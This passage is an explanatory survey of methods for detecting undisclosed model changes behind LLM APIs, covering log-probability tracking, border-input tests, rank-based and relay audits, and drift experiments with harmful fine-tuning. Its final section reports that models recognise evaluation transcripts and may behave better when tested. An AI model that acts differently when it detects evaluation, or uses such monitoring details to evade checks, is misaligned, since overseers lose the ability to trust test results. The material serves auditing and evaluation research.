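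The researchers tested log-probability tracking on 290 versions of five small open models, which they had altered by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. They compared it with two alternatives. One measured accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other was model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025. It applies maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the average-similarity measure described earlier, to the text of the responses, and measures similarity by counting the positions at which two responses differ. The researchers ran it on 25 prompts with responses of 50 tokens.

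The table gives each method's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
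| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking has a large advantage in cost, but the overall difference in accuracy between it and algebra questions is less certain because their intervals overlap. It was clearly better at detecting the smallest changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA changed the models much less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

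The method works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many providers, 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) did so. An endpoint here is one model served by one provider.

### Suspected changes in live services

The researchers then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. For the live data, they replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

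This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, although one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, nobody can calculate how many alerts were false or how many changes the rule missed.

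The rule probably missed many small changes. An average shift of 1.0 in log probability means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The rule could also miss a gradual change, because it compares each day with the day before, like the moving reference described earlier.

### Prompts on the edge between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs few tokens and works on endpoints that return only text. It sets the temperature to zero, at which the model should always pick its most probable token. For most prompts, a small change to the model leaves that token the same, so the customer sees no difference. But for some prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding or small variations on the server decide which one appears, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

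These border inputs are easy to find by trial and error. The program sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that get differing answers. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Every later check collects three answers per prompt, or 15 in all.

Suppose an unchanged model gives answer A half the time and answer B the other half on each of five prompts. The three new answers to one prompt will all match 25% of the time, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of a match on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If a change has made the model always give the same answer to each prompt, the three answers will match on all five prompts every time.

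On altered open models, the test reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model equality testing reached 0.61 in a cheaper configuration that cost about the same, and 0.88 in one that cost $67 a year. In a survey of 131 commercial endpoints, the researchers found at least one border input for 73% to 78% of them, depending on how long they searched and what method they used.

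They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog independently supports one of these findings, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Two of the other changes may be connected with a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

### Comparing an API with a trusted copy

A test can also compare an endpoint with a copy of the model that is known to be correct, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does for models with public weights. For each prompt, the auditor gets one response from the API and many from a copy on their own machine. The test scores each response by the typical rank of its tokens in the copy's list of probable next tokens, then finds where the API's score ranks among the copy's scores, on a scale from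 0 to 1.

If the two models are the same, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far *n* sorted ranks, *r*(1) to *r*(*n*), are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*(*i*))², summed over *i* from 1 to *n*.

With four prompts and ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is about 0.02. With ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, it is about 0.61, above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.46. The high ranks would show that the API's responses are less typical than the copy's.

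Zhu and colleagues report that, for the same number of API requests, their test had more power than MMD or a KS test in every situation they tried. The test works with ordinary user prompts, which a dishonest provider would find harder to recognise and redirect to the correct model. A large operator could use the same test on its own service, comparing each route with one trusted server to check that its responses are still correct.

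When the weights are not public, the auditor can use the developer's API as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit companies that resell access to other companies' models. They ask the model to pick an item, such as a letter, number or colour, from a short list, because models differ in which items they pick most often, even when told to choose at random. An audit uses five prompts and 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

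The program calculates a p-value for each prompt and combines the five p-values with a method that gives most weight to strong evidence from any one of them. If one p-value is 0.1% and the others are unremarkable, the combined value is about 0.5%. In tests with 16 models, this detected most cases in which one model had replaced another. But for some models, even minor configuration changes produced an alert when the model was the same.

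None of these tests shows whether a difference matters, so an alert is only a reason to grade more responses. A new kind of chip could shift log probabilities without affecting the flagged rate, while a change that only affects long tasks might barely affect the first token after "x".

### Measuring drift of a known size

Kaplan used fixed questions to measure changes in behaviour directly, and tested the method on changes of known strength. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers, or dose. He compared each fine-tuned model with a version of the same model that had the same amount of training on correct answers only, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general.

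One set of questions tested for self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task does not require. The set had 30 questions, each written as six paraphrases. Paraphrases of the same question gave similar results, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. The 180 prompts could therefore provide as little information as 60 independent ones, so Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit.

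For the null test, each of 40 model configurations answered all the questions twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models and 2–16% from the grader, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better grader would.

Qwen can reason before it answers, and whether it did so had a large effect. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers changed from the reference. Llama has no reasoning mode, and Kaplan did not train it at the two lower doses.

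| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, no dose up to 75% produced a detectable change, although the test could detect a drop of about three points. With reasoning off, the same model gave 30 points fewer acceptable answers at the 75% dose. (The drop of 4.7 points at 25% is within the range of chance.)

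Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and five points after 256 tokens of it. This may be partly because reasoning also improved the reference model, from 84% to 94% acceptable answers, which left less room for a difference to show. The training answers also contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model responds when it answers directly.

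The two models are small, and most doses had only one training run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large commercial service. The result still gives operators a reason to test every reasoning setting users can choose. If an operator lowers the default effort, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, users could encounter a change that did not appear in earlier tests at the higher setting.

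### What a fixed set of prompts can miss

A fixed set of prompts tests only the situations it contains. If a certain kind of request makes up 0.5% of the invented service's traffic, a random set of 200 prompts has a 37% chance of including none. Williams and colleagues point out that even a replay of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in every 10 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this with weights, as in the designs described earlier. This doesn't help when a new model comes with a new tool, because old conversations contain no requests that use it.

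The operator can add recent prompts regularly, but both versions then have to answer them. This is possible only while the old version still runs, because it has no saved responses to the new prompts.

Fixing the prompts also doesn't make the responses independent. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* explains that the other requests in the batch can slightly alter the result. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. Twenty-four probes sent within a minute may share a batch or a machine and reveal little about the rest of the service. Sending them hourly covers more conditions, including busy and quiet times of day.

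Differences between machines can be as large as the changes a test is meant to detect. In Kaplan's experiments, the same unmodified model gave results that varied by up to about three points from one server to another, as much as the smallest change he could detect with the model's reasoning turned on. He therefore recommends running all versions on the same server. This isolates the model, but the test would miss a fault in the hardware that serves real users.

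A few probes from outside are also unlikely to find such a fault. The routing error at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of requests for one model. If each request was equally likely to be misrouted, a customer sending 24 probes a day would have one misrouted about every five days. But the routing was sticky, so one customer's probes might have gone to the wrong servers repeatedly or not at all.

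### When the model can recognise a test

Test prompts often look different from real ones. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and had it judge whether each came from a test or from real use. The tests included public maths and coding benchmarks and tests for scheming and cheating. The model classified 98.9–100% of the records from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Many of the mistakes on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

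A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 1.2–26.8% of the scheming and cheating tests, but in only 0.018% of production conversations. For this and the other measures of test recognition, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

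Recognising tests can distort a comparison between versions even when both receive the same prompts. If a new version recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, it will look safer even if its behaviour in real use is unchanged. Versions differ in how often they mention being tested, from about 10 in 100,000 turns of production traffic with GPT-5.2 to about 2 with GPT-5.4.

Kaplan looked for signs of this problem in his own results. Two language models rated his questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they resembled a test. Among the 30 self-interest questions, the more test-like ones showed no more or less drift than the others. But Kaplan had caused that drift by fine-tuning, and he did not test a model that deliberately hides a change when it recognises a test. He also had no real user questions for comparison. An operator who has them can check whether a difference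 found with written test questions also appears when both versions respond to recent user conversations.
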